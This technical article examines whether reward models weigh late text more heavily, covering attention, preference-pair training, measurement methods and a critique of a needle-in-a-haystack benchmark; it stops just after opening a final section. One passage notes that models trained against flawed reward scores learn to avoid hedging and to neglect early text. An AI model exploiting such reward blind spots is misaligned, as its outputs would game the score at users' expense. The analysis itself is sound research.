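# Position effects in reward models: whether later text counts for more, and what preference data has to do with it

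## How a reward model reads text and learns from pairs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score or a verdict on the response. Language model developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People or a carefully prompted language model compare responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to train another language model or to pick the best of several outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

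A reward model may judge all parts of a response evenly or give more weight to the end. The difference hardly matters for a one-sentence response, but it matters in practice now that language models write answers thousands of words long. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-form RewardBench* that one reward model caught errors near the end of a long response more often than errors elsewhere. They guessed that its training data was the cause but did not test this, and the cause remains unsettled. The model's architecture, the formula used to train it and the data could each contribute, so it helps to know what each of them does.

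### From tokens to a score

The most common design is the classifier reward model. Developers take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that outputs a single number. OpenAI built the reward model for its InstructGPT assistants this way from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The method has barely changed since. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, uses it with two small Qwen3 models.

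*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) illustrates the design with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the response "Paris". The model receives the prompt and response as one continuous text. A tokeniser first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt becomes roughly seven tokens and "Paris" becomes one, with one more token to mark the end of the text. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector must also include some information about the token's position in the sequence, because the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no other built-in step that processes words in order.

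The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates all of them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Part of each layer processes every position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made it the basis of the architecture.

In attention, each token gathers information from the positions it can attend to. For each of those positions, the model computes a match score from a "query" vector made from the current token and a "key" vector made from the token at that position. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The model then multiplies each position's "value" vector by its weight and adds the results to get the token's new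 information.

Take an input of only three tokens, "France", "?" and "Paris", and suppose that the match scores for "Paris" are 2, 1 and 0. The powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of what "Paris" gathers in this step comes from "France". With match scores of 1 and 0 for the question mark, the full set of weights looks like this:

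| Token that is reading | Weight on "France" | Weight on "?" | Weight on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "?" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| "Paris" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The zeros in the upper right come from the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce it by setting the match scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights exactly zero. Language models need the mask because they learn by predicting the next token and must not have access to that token. A reward model built from a language model keeps the mask, even though it receives the complete response and doesn't predict the next token.

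An attention weight describes a single step at a single head, and it does not measure how much a word contributed to the final score. The original transformer had six layers in a stack and eight attention "heads" in every layer, each with its own weights. From the second layer on, the hidden state at "Paris" already contains information taken from "France", so a later token that puts a large weight on "Paris" may be collecting information about France.

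The mask prevents "France" from attending to the response that follows it, so its hidden states are the same whether the response is "Paris" or "Lyon". The prompt can therefore affect the comparison between the two answers only through later tokens that use information from it.

Of the nine tokens in the full example, only the end marker can draw on all the others, so the score is computed from its final hidden state and it can be called the scoring token. In practice, it is the last token of the input, not counting any padding added to make texts in a batch equally long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast, single-pass models, compares it to the classification marker of BERT, an older text model. BERT had no causal mask, so its marker could go at the front, but a model with the mask has to put the equivalent at the end.

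The linear layer multiplies each number in the final hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products, and adds a constant to get the score. If the hidden state had only three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), the learned weights were (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and the constant were zero, the score would be 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5. The arithmetic is the same for real hidden states, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The final hidden state is the layer's only input, so information about a mistake in an essay's opening paragraph must reach that vector to affect the score.

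A developer can also apply the linear layer to earlier tokens. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven standard reward models on a public set of about 80,000 preference comparisons, holding back a tenth of the data for testing. The models picked the better response in 84% to 94% of cases when the score was taken at the last token, but in only 48% to 60% when it was taken halfway through each response. Guessing would give 50%. This shows that a standard reward model keeps no running score of quality as the text goes along. The models may still use the first half, because training required a usable score only at the last token, and that score may depend heavily on hidden states from earlier in the response.

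### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair is one prompt with two responses, a chosen one, which a person or a model preferred, and a rejected one. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and every two responses in a ranking formed a pair, so nine responses gave 36 pairs. The labels are noisy. Any two of the labellers who produced the training data agreed about 73% of the time.

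Pairs also vary widely in how similar their two responses are. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, the chosen response refuses a harmful request and the rejected response complies, so the two texts have almost nothing in common. In the other, both responses attempt the same coding problem and look nearly identical, but a single logical error makes one of them useless.

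To learn from such pairs, developers need a formula that connects two scores to one choice. The usual one rests on a model of paired comparisons that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is the strength of i divided by the sum of both strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the fraction simplifies to σ(r_i − r_j). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

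L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose "Paris" scores 1.5 and the rejected answer "Lyon" scores −0.5. The gap is 2, the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to the labeller's choice, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.13. Now suppose the model instead scores "Lyon" 1 point higher than "Paris". The gap is −1, the probability falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the linear layer and the language model beneath it to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, and the adjustments get smaller as the gap grows.

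The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 99.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and −0.5, so a single score is meaningful only in comparison with others. The InstructGPT team therefore set a zero point by shifting all scores so that responses written by its own labellers averaged zero.

The formula contains only the two scores. It has no term for where the responses differ or for which sentence made the labeller prefer one of them, so a pair that differs in its first line and a pair that differs in its last line produce the same loss if the score gaps are equal. A tilt towards late text would therefore have to come from the architecture, the data, or the way the two interact during training. Xie and colleagues show that the size of each training adjustment depends partly on how far apart the final hidden states of the two responses lie.

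### Reward models that write their verdict

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next word and uses it to write the judgement as text. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a developer can either use the probability of a particular word, such as "yes", as the score or let the model write a critique that ends in a verdict. Many generative reward models are ordinary chat models with suitable instructions. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for this, which contains the user's question, then assistant A's answer, then assistant B's answer, and asks for a short explanation followed by A, B or a tie.

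A classifier reward model processes answers such as "Paris" and "Lyon" in separate passes, so neither answer can affect the hidden states of the other. A generative comparison puts both answers in the same input, where the causal mask lets the tokens of answer B attend to answer A but not the reverse. The model writes its verdict last, so the verdict can depend on everything before it, including the model's own explanation.

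Reading the responses together can help a model judge them. Huang and colleagues tested several generative models in two modes on their benchmark, where most items have one good response and three worse ones. GPT-4o reached 41% when it scored each response and 61% when it picked the best from the full set. The gap arose mainly because the model often gave different responses the same score, and the benchmark counted ties as mistakes. A classifier reward model rarely produces ties, since its score can take any value.

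### What "position" can mean

The literature uses "position bias" for several effects that have little to do with each other.

One type of position effect depends on where an error appears in a response. An essay on France might name the wrong capital in its first paragraph or its last. If a reward model penalizes the error in only one of these cases, the error's position has affected the score. Huang and colleagues found this type of effect.

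A reward model may also give the prompt too little weight relative to the response. Changing "France" to "Italy" in the prompt while keeping the answer "Paris" should lower the score sharply. If the score barely changes, the model is scoring the response almost independently of the prompt. Because the prompt always comes first, this can look like a general neglect of early text.

The order of listed answers is a separate matter. If a generative reward model prefers "Paris" when "Paris" is listed first and "Lyon" when "Lyon" is, its verdict depends on the order of the answers rather than their content. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports effects in both directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the first answer about 60% of the time, while the project's own fine-tuned model initially gave higher scores to the second. A classifier reward model processes one response at a time, so it cannot show this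 effect in normal use. It can if someone writes several options into a single text, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues did with five such models in *One Bias After Another* (2026).

Mixing these up easily leads to bad inferences, as the explanation that Huang and colleagues offer for their own result shows. They point out that the two members of a preference pair share the instruction and so tend to differ in the later part of the input. That could lead a model to give little weight to the prompt, but it does not by itself explain why the model would miss an error in the first paragraph of the response, since two responses can differ from their first word. For the explanation to work, chosen and rejected responses in the training data must also resemble each other more at the start than at the end.

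### When the score trains another model

A blind spot of this kind is more serious in reinforcement learning, where the language model is trained to raise the score, than in ranking finished texts, where it would be a minor defect. The InstructGPT procedure draws a prompt, has the language model write a complete response, and gets one score for it from the reward model. It then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, but the training has no separate signal for which sentences were good.

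A language model trained against a reward model's scores can pick up flaws in those scores. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer included the expression of doubt, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Training against such scores rewards a language model for not hedging, whether or not its answer is correct. Similarly, if mistakes in the first half of a long response lower the score less than mistakes in the second half, training puts less pressure on the language model to get the first half right.

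## How position effects are measured

To test whether a reward model neglects early text, a researcher can inspect quantities inside the model, or edit the text and record how the score changes. Of the internal quantities, attention weights require the least extra computation because the model already produces them, but they are also the easiest to misread.

### Attention from the scoring token

The usual procedure averages the scoring token's attention weights for each position over heads and layers, then compares segments of the text. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, cut the conversation before each response into five equal-length segments, and computed each segment's share of the attention. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*,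 divided the prompt and response together into ten equal segments.

In the model of Dou and colleagues, the marker that opens the input and the marker between conversation and response together took 60% to 89% of the attention weight, depending on the layer. Researchers call such tokens, which have no content of their own, attention sinks. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and in most trained transformers it goes to the first position. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average, and 83% in one layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports the softmax explanation with an experiment in which models of up to 1 billion parameters formed no sinks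 when attention weights no longer had to sum to one.

A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that sink tokens have the smallest value vectors. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats this mismatch between high weight and small contribution as the defining feature of a sink. Sinks may still carry some information, though. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output.

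The largest attention sink is usually at the start of the input, so a raw attention plot can suggest that a model strongly prefers early text even when its score depends mainly on the last paragraph. Leaving out the special tokens and rescaling the remaining attention weights removes this distortion, but it also hides any information the sinks carry.

Segments of unequal length cause a similar problem. If the scoring token spread its attention evenly over a 50-token prompt and a 450-token response, the response would get 90% of the total, even though every token got the same amount. Dou and colleagues made the five parts of the conversation equal but treated the response as one block, so that block's share partly reflects its length. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) divides the total for each image region by the number of tokens in it. This corrects for length,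 but it gives a low average to a long sentence with one decisive word.

### Does attention explain a decision?

Even a clean attention plot may be weak evidence of why a model gave a particular output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence. One of their networks classified a film review as negative and put a large weight on the word "waste". They found a different set of weights, concentrated on words such as "was", that produced the same output. Across a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting the word was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, but it rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. The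 correlation was probably lower in the recurrent network because its hidden state at each word also contains information about neighbouring words, as a transformer's does after the first layer.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, although the network had learned its weights and other parameters together. Finding a second set of weights also doesn't show that the first set explains nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their own network to produce alternative weights, then gave several sets of weights to a simple model without access to neighbouring words. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.905 with the original weights,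 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an explanation. For position effects, the relevant question is narrower, namely whether the score would change if the text at a given place changed. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) study this kind of question in transformers that write text. They asked a small language model for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a match report. One attention head gave large weights to the three distances that appeared in the answer, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging the weights over all heads mixes the useful heads with the rest.

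Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore removed random sets of passages, recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict those changes. The weighted attention then performed about as well as methods that need many removals for every new text. Attention can thus estimate influence once it has been calibrated against actual removals, a step that a plain average omits.

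### Removing parts of the text

A masking test measures a segment's influence directly. The researcher removes the segment, runs the model again, and records the change in the score or in the share of pairs the model ranks correctly.

Zang masked the ten segments from front to back, and accuracy held up until about 80% of the text was gone. This procedure never removes the end while leaving the start in place, so it can't show whether the last fifth counts most. If any fifth of the text were enough to identify the better response, masking from either end would give the same curve. Running the test in both directions would distinguish these two possibilities.

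Removing one segment at a time can also miss the effect of segments that repeat each other. If an essay gives the wrong capital in both its introduction and its conclusion, removing either sentence may barely change the score, because the other still lowers it. Both sentences then look unimportant. Removing random combinations of segments, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, can reveal this overlap, although a formula that adds up separate effects cannot fully describe it.

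Masked text also differs from anything in the training data. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out that a sequence model that never encountered a mask during training has to extrapolate when it gets one, so its output may not reflect only the missing information. The paper proposes training with random masks. For an ordinary reward model, deleting a paragraph leaves a gap in the argument and moves all later tokens to earlier positions, while replacing it with filler keeps their positions but adds strange text. The score may fall more because of this damage than because of the lost content. Applying the same mask to both members of a preference pair helps, since some of the damage cancels out in the difference between their scores.

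### Inserting an error

An error-insertion test keeps the text whole. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write responses to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a factual error or a harmful phrase into one copy of each response, and a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in the other. A model passes if it prefers the clean copy. The matched passage is an important control because any inserted sentence may interrupt the flow, and a model could otherwise pass by penalising the interruption.

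For a classifier reward model, the natural measure is the gap between the two scores. If p is the place of the insertion, then

D(p) = score with a correct sentence at p − score with an error at p

A positive value means that the error lowered the score. The prompt and the rest of the response are identical, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores cancels out. The causal mask keeps the hidden states before p identical too, so the gap must come from the inserted sentence and its effect on later tokens.

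Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which D(p) is above zero. It ignores the size of the gap, which can hide a position effect completely. Suppose a researcher inserts errors into four responses at three places each and gets these values:

| Place of the error | D(p) in the four responses | Mean D(p) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the start | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, −0.1 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Middle | 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, −0.3 | 0.6 | 75% |
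| Near the end | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, −0.5 | 1.0 | 75% |

Accuracy is the same wherever the error appears, but a late error lowers the score five times as much as an early one. This matters in practice because competing responses also differ in other ways. If one response scores 0.5 points higher for style, it will still win with an average early error but lose with an average late one.

The mean can mislead too. Gaps of 2.0, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2 average 0.5, as do four gaps of 0.5, but accuracy is 50% for the first set and 100% for the second, so it is best to report both measures. Because some models' scores may range far more widely than others', comparing D(p) between models also requires a common scale, for example dividing it by the spread of each model's scores over ordinary responses.

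Huang and colleagues reported accuracy for each combination of response length and error position. Their design allowed one insertion per 1,000 tokens, so an 8,000-token response had eight. With 100 instructions and two error types, this gives 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2 = 7,200 pairs, which matches their total and implies about 100 pairs per cell of the grid.

A grid cell with 100 pairs gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. The standard error of a proportion is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n the number of pairs. At 80% accuracy and 100 pairs, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Two independent cells of this size would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Halving the error to 2 points would take 400 pairs per cell. In a grid of 36 cells, one or two will fall outside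 their 95% intervals by chance, so a steady trend across many cells is better evidence than a single outlying cell.

### Moving the same passage

In Huang and colleagues' factual-error test, GPT-4o wrote each error to fit the surrounding text, so errors at different positions also differed in content. If the later errors happened to be more obvious, accuracy would rise towards the end even if position had no effect. Their safety test reduces this risk by using ready-made harmful phrases.

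Tests of information retrieval isolate the effect of position by moving one item without changing it. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave language models a list of 50 key-value pairs, asked for the value of one key, and varied that pair's place in the list. The order of such a list has no meaning, so only the pair's position changes.

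Prose is less convenient because a sentence can fit better in some places than in others. "The capital of France is Lyon" may fit the opening paragraph of an essay on France but sound odd in its conclusion. A researcher can deal with much of this problem by combining the two methods, inserting the same correct sentence and the same wrong sentence at every place in the same response and computing D(p) each time. An awkward fit lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference. The error may still contradict more of the nearby text in some places than in others.

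The number of inserted items should also stay fixed, or at least not change together with their placement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes a retrieval test with this flaw. The test hid several target strings, called needles, in a long text and counted a trial as correct only if the model found all of them. The success rate was 25% with four needles and 85% with eight. If the chance of finding each needle had stayed the same and the needles were independent, doubling their number should have cut the rate to about 6%.

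The program that placed the needles caused the result. With eight needles, it put more of them near the end of the text, where they were easier to find, so the test changed both the number of needles and their positions. Verma discarded the result and repeated the four-needle test with fixed positions and exact scoring. Qwen3-8B then found all four needles in 30 out of 30 trials at every length tested, up to 28,000 tokens.

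Whether placement matters can also depend on the task. *Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024) placed needles, the items to be retrieved, either at random or next to each other. When Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the keys to look up, the arrangement made no difference. When models had to find every key that contained a special character, they did better if the needles were clustered.

### Start, end or relative depth

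"Late in the response" can mean far from the start, close to the scoring token, or at a large relative depth. In a response of fixed length L, an error s tokens from the start is L − s tokens from the end and has a relative depth of s/L. Any one of these numbers fixes the other two, so a test at a single length cannot show which of them matters. Varying the length separates them:

| Response length (tokens) | Distance from start | Distance from end | Relative depth |
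|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 3,800 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 | 0.80 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 | 0.20 |

Suppose D(p) is 0.5 when the error is 200 tokens into the short response, which is 1,000 tokens long. If only distance from the start matters, D(p) should also be 0.5 when the error is 200 tokens into the long response, which is 4,000 tokens long. If only distance from the scoring token matters, D(p) should be 0.5 when the error is 3,200 tokens into the long response, and if only relative depth matters, when it is 800 tokens in.

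Length may have its own effect, since one mistake is a smaller part of a longer text. The distances from the start and end always add up to the length, so if all three had linear effects on D(p), no amount of data could separate them without a further assumption. A longer prompt moves every token of the response further from the start of the input without changing its distance from the scoring token, so varying the prompt's length shows whether distance from the start of the input or the start of the response matters.

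Deciding too early whether to measure position in tokens or as a fraction of length can blur a real effect. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) pools attention by relative position, which makes inputs of different lengths easy to plot together. But if a reward model gave extra weight to the last 500 tokens, those tokens would make up half of a 1,000-token response and a sixteenth of an 8,000-token one, and the pooled curve would show a gradual slope that no single response has.

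Token counts for the same text differ between models. Roberts and colleagues found that one pair of random identifiers took about 50 tokens in GPT-4o and 75 in Gemini 1.5. Two models tested at "4,000 tokens" may therefore receive texts of quite different lengths. Giving both models the same text and measuring position in characters avoids this.

### Gradients

Inserting errors at every place in thousands of responses takes many runs of the model, but gradient attribution estimates the influence of all tokens at once. It computes how fast the score changes as each token's input vector changes, then combines these rates into one number per token. Jain and Wallace found that gradients agreed with the effects of deleting words more closely than attention weights did.

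A gradient describes only small changes, however. If the score rises by one point per unit of a signal's strength up to a strength of 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at a strength of 2 is zero, even though removing the signal would lower the score by 1 point. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several steps between a baseline and the real input. In this example, the gradients at strengths of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average, 0.5, multiplied by the total change in strength, 2, gives the correct answer of 1.

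The result depends on the baseline, so, as with masks, somebody has to decide what the text would contain if the passage were absent. For position effects in preference pairs, it also makes sense to take gradients of the difference between the two scores, since a word that raises both equally doesn't affect the choice.

### Swapping internal states

Activation patching traces how an error affects the score inside the model. The researcher runs the model on the correct copy from an insertion test and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the copy with the error, replacing the hidden state at a chosen token and layer with the saved one. If the correct copy scores 1.5, the faulty copy 0.9 and the patched run 1.3, the swap has restored 0.4 of the 0.6-point gap, or 67%.

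Repeating this patching across tokens and layers shows where the difference lies at each stage. In an early layer, restoring the gap might require patching the states at the error itself. If patching the states of the closing paragraph restores most of the gap in a later layer, information about the error has moved to that paragraph. Patching before the insertion never changes the score, because the states there are identical. Patching the scoring token's final hidden state always restores the whole gap, because the score depends only on that state. The two inserted sentences should have the same number of tokens so that the positions line up.

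*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an online study of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used gradients to make such a search practical. It broke the hidden states of six layers into 32,000 "features" each, meant to represent recognisable properties of the text. It then estimated each feature's effect with attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, using four steps of integrated gradients. To check the estimates, the study removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to test all 32,000. Removing a feature for the phrase "I don't know" raised the score of one chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected response's score unchanged.

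A patched run combines states from two texts, possibly in a way that no real input would produce. The restored share is also unstable when the original gap is small. If an early error lowers the score by only 0.02 points, a change of 0.01 counts as half the effect, so patching is least reliable for errors that barely change the reward model's score.

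## Whether reward models catch late errors more often than early ones

Most of the evidence that a reward model can overlook early errors comes from one experiment in *Long-form RewardBench*, a benchmark that covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and reasoning. Huang and colleagues used the benchmark to compare more than 20 reward models. In the experiment, which they called a needle-in-a-haystack test, they inserted errors into responses.

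### The design of the needle test

Huang and colleagues picked 100 instructions at random from the benchmark, leaving out reasoning tasks because an inserted error would break the logic of a derivation. They used Gemini 2.5 to write responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, since most language models had trouble writing more than 1,000 tokens on request. They extended any response that was too short. Each test pair compares two copies of a response, one with an inserted error and the other with a matched harmless passage in the same place.

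The description of the insertions is ambiguous. With one insertion per 1,000 tokens, an 8,000-token response could yield eight pairs with one error each or one pair with eight errors. The reported total of 7,200 pairs fits only the first reading, since the second would give 100 instructions × 8 lengths × 2 error types = 1,600 pairs. The second also makes little sense, because a pair with errors throughout could not show which position mattered.

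Huang and colleagues describe the insertions as both evenly distributed and random, so their exact placement is not fully clear. An error in the last 1,000 tokens may always lie at about the same distance from the end, or it may lie anywhere in that stretch. A broad trend would look the same either way, but the uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether distance in tokens or relative depth matters. A 1,000-token response has only one insertion, so the test can compare positions within the same response only from 2,000 tokens upwards.

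### Results for a classifier and for GPT-4o

Huang and colleagues ran the test on one classifier and one generative reward model. The classifier was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which Skywork trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The generative model was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The classifier had scored 68% on the benchmark's ordinary items, and GPT-4o had scored 61%.

The classifier was more accurate when the error was near the end of the response, and its accuracy depended less on response length than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer ones. It missed errors in the middle more often than errors at the beginning or end. Huang and colleagues describe the link between error position and the classifier's accuracy as strong, but their discussion gives no coefficient, so the size of the effect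 is less well documented than its direction.

Both models did better near the end than in the middle, but only GPT-4o also did well at the start. So only the classifier's results fit a general claim that reward models favour late text.

GPT-4o's results resemble the "lost in the middle" pattern, which researchers reported in 2023. They found that language models working with long inputs made better use of information at the beginning or end than in the middle. The match with the needle test is less exact, though, if GPT-4o received both copies in one input, as it did for its main benchmark score. An error at the end of the first copy or the start of the second would then lie in the middle of the whole input.

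Suppose that accuracy depends only on how far the error is from the middle of the input, and that the faulty copy comes first half the time. An error at the start of a response is then either at the start of the input, half the input's length from the middle, or in the middle itself, so its average distance is a quarter of the length. An error halfway through a response is always a quarter of the length from the middle. If accuracy rose in proportion to distance, average accuracy would be the same for both positions and there would be no dip. Accuracy would have to rise more steeply towards the ends of the input to produce the dip that Huang and colleagues found, or GPT-4o would have to treat each response more or less as a separate text.

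Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's misses in the factual test, because GPT-4o wrote the false statements itself. The much smaller Skywork model may not know some of the facts, but this lack of knowledge would lower its accuracy at every position, so it can't easily explain why late errors were easier to catch.

### How far the result extends

The test covered only one model of each kind, so it can't show that classifiers in general favour late text or that generative models in general neglect the middle. The two models also differ in size, training data and developer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 both scored above 74% on the benchmark when choosing among responses, 13 points more than GPT-4o, so a stronger judge might show a smaller dip or none.

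Both models were also fairly old when the results appeared in March 2026. Skywork (2024) posted the classifier in October 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes successors trained on 26 million preference pairs, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. No one appears to have published a needle test on these or other newer reward models.

Related studies of newer models have mostly varied something other than the position of an error. Fein and colleagues tested three models from the V2 series for position effects by moving the correct option within a list in the prompt. *LongRM* (2025) measures how the accuracy of generative reward models changes with the length of the material supplied with a question. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measures position bias by swapping the order of two long outputs. A reward model could do well on all three tests and still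 miss a wrong date in the first paragraph of an essay.

The inserted errors are also artificial because they don't affect the text that follows, as early mistakes in real essays often do. If an essay's introduction names Lyon as the capital of France, a later paragraph may place the French parliament there, giving a reward model that relies on the end of the text another chance to detect the error. The needle test may therefore overstate how often a reward model misses early mistakes on which the rest of a response depends. It is more realistic for isolated slips, such as a wrong date that never comes up again.

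The text around the errors may also differ by position. Huang and colleagues don't say where they added material to responses that were too short. If they added it at the end, the last part of a long response may be more repetitive than the rest, and an error might stand out more there. The matched passage in the clean copy doesn't correct for that.

Huang and colleagues report only accuracy, although they could have computed the score gap D(p) from the classifier's scores. It's therefore unclear whether early errors barely affect the score or just lower it less consistently than late errors do.

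### Errors in step-by-step reasoning

The needle test doesn't cover reasoning, but several benchmarks for process reward models do. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response, and developers use it mainly for mathematics. *PRMBench* (2025) contains 6,216 solutions with about 13 labelled steps each, many altered to include an error. Process reward models such as Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B were gradually better at recognising faulty steps that came later in a solution. Proprietary language models, a group that includes GPT-4o, were about equally accurate at all positions.

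This resembles the result for the Skywork classifier, but if distance from the scoring token explains that result, it can hardly explain this one. A process reward model normally computes the score for each step at the end of that step, so an error in step 3 is as close to its scoring point as an error in step 9. Later steps do have more text before them, which may help a model detect inconsistencies.

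The improvement might also reflect a change in how strict the model is. ReasonEval-7B correctly classified 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of faulty ones, so it accepted most steps of both kinds. If a model like this rejected steps more readily as a solution went on, it would catch more late errors without getting better at distinguishing faulty steps from correct ones. Huang and colleagues' design avoids this problem because the insertion is at the same place in both copies, so a general tendency to score late text lower would affect both scores.

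*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and the language model o3-mini tended to place errors later than they occurred. The paper interprets this as slowness to detect early errors, but a high rate of missed errors could produce the same shift. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM recognised only 42.9% of faulty steps. If every step after the first mistake is also faulty, and the model recognises each one independently with probability 0.429, the first step it flags will on average be faulty step number 1/0.429 ≈ 2.3. That is more than one step too late, even if position has no effect on detection.

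On *MPBench* (2025), which combines text and images, the effect of an error's position depended on the task. Position made little difference when models judged whether individual steps were correct, though in some cases they did better on later steps. When models had to search for a correct reasoning path, their performance generally fell as the error came later.

These benchmarks show that models other than the Skywork classifier also catch late errors more often than early ones. But they don't confirm the needle test's result, because a model that scores every step never has to carry information about an early error to the end of a long response.

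### The explanation from shared instructions

Huang and colleagues attribute the classifier's advantage on late errors to the instruction that both members of a training pair share. They argue that the shared instruction makes the model attend mostly to the second half of the input, but they did not measure attention. A shared instruction could teach a model to neglect the prompt, but not to give more weight to the last paragraph of a response than to the first.

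In the classifier's training data, the prompt shared by the two inputs in a pair was usually a small part of each. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 81,973 preference pairs with an average of 96 tokens in the prompt and 527 in the response. The prompt therefore made up about 15% of an average input, and the two inputs could differ in the other 85%. Skywork removed 4,957 of these pairs for version 0.2 because they overlapped with test prompts, but that was too few to change the averages much.

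Suppose the model had learned to ignore the first 15% of any input. With a 96-token prompt and an 8,000-token response, it would ignore the prompt and roughly the first 1,100 tokens of the response. Accuracy would be low for errors there and about the same everywhere after that. If the model had instead learned to ignore the first 100 tokens or so, it would ignore little beyond the prompt, and accuracy would be about the same throughout the response. Neither rule would make errors easier to catch near the end than in the middle.

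The explanation therefore still requires responses that start out alike, and in some of the training pairs they clearly don't. The collection includes 6,709 pairs from a safety dataset in which one response refuses a request and the other complies, and a refusal usually differs from compliance in its opening words. Nikulkov also found that a Llama model trained on this collection to score partial responses picked the preferred one from the first halves 84.7% of the time, so the early text contained plenty of usable information.

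### Short training responses as a possible cause

Alternatively, the classifier may have learned to rely on text near the scoring token at the end of the response because its training responses were short. Huang and colleagues neither state nor test this hypothesis.

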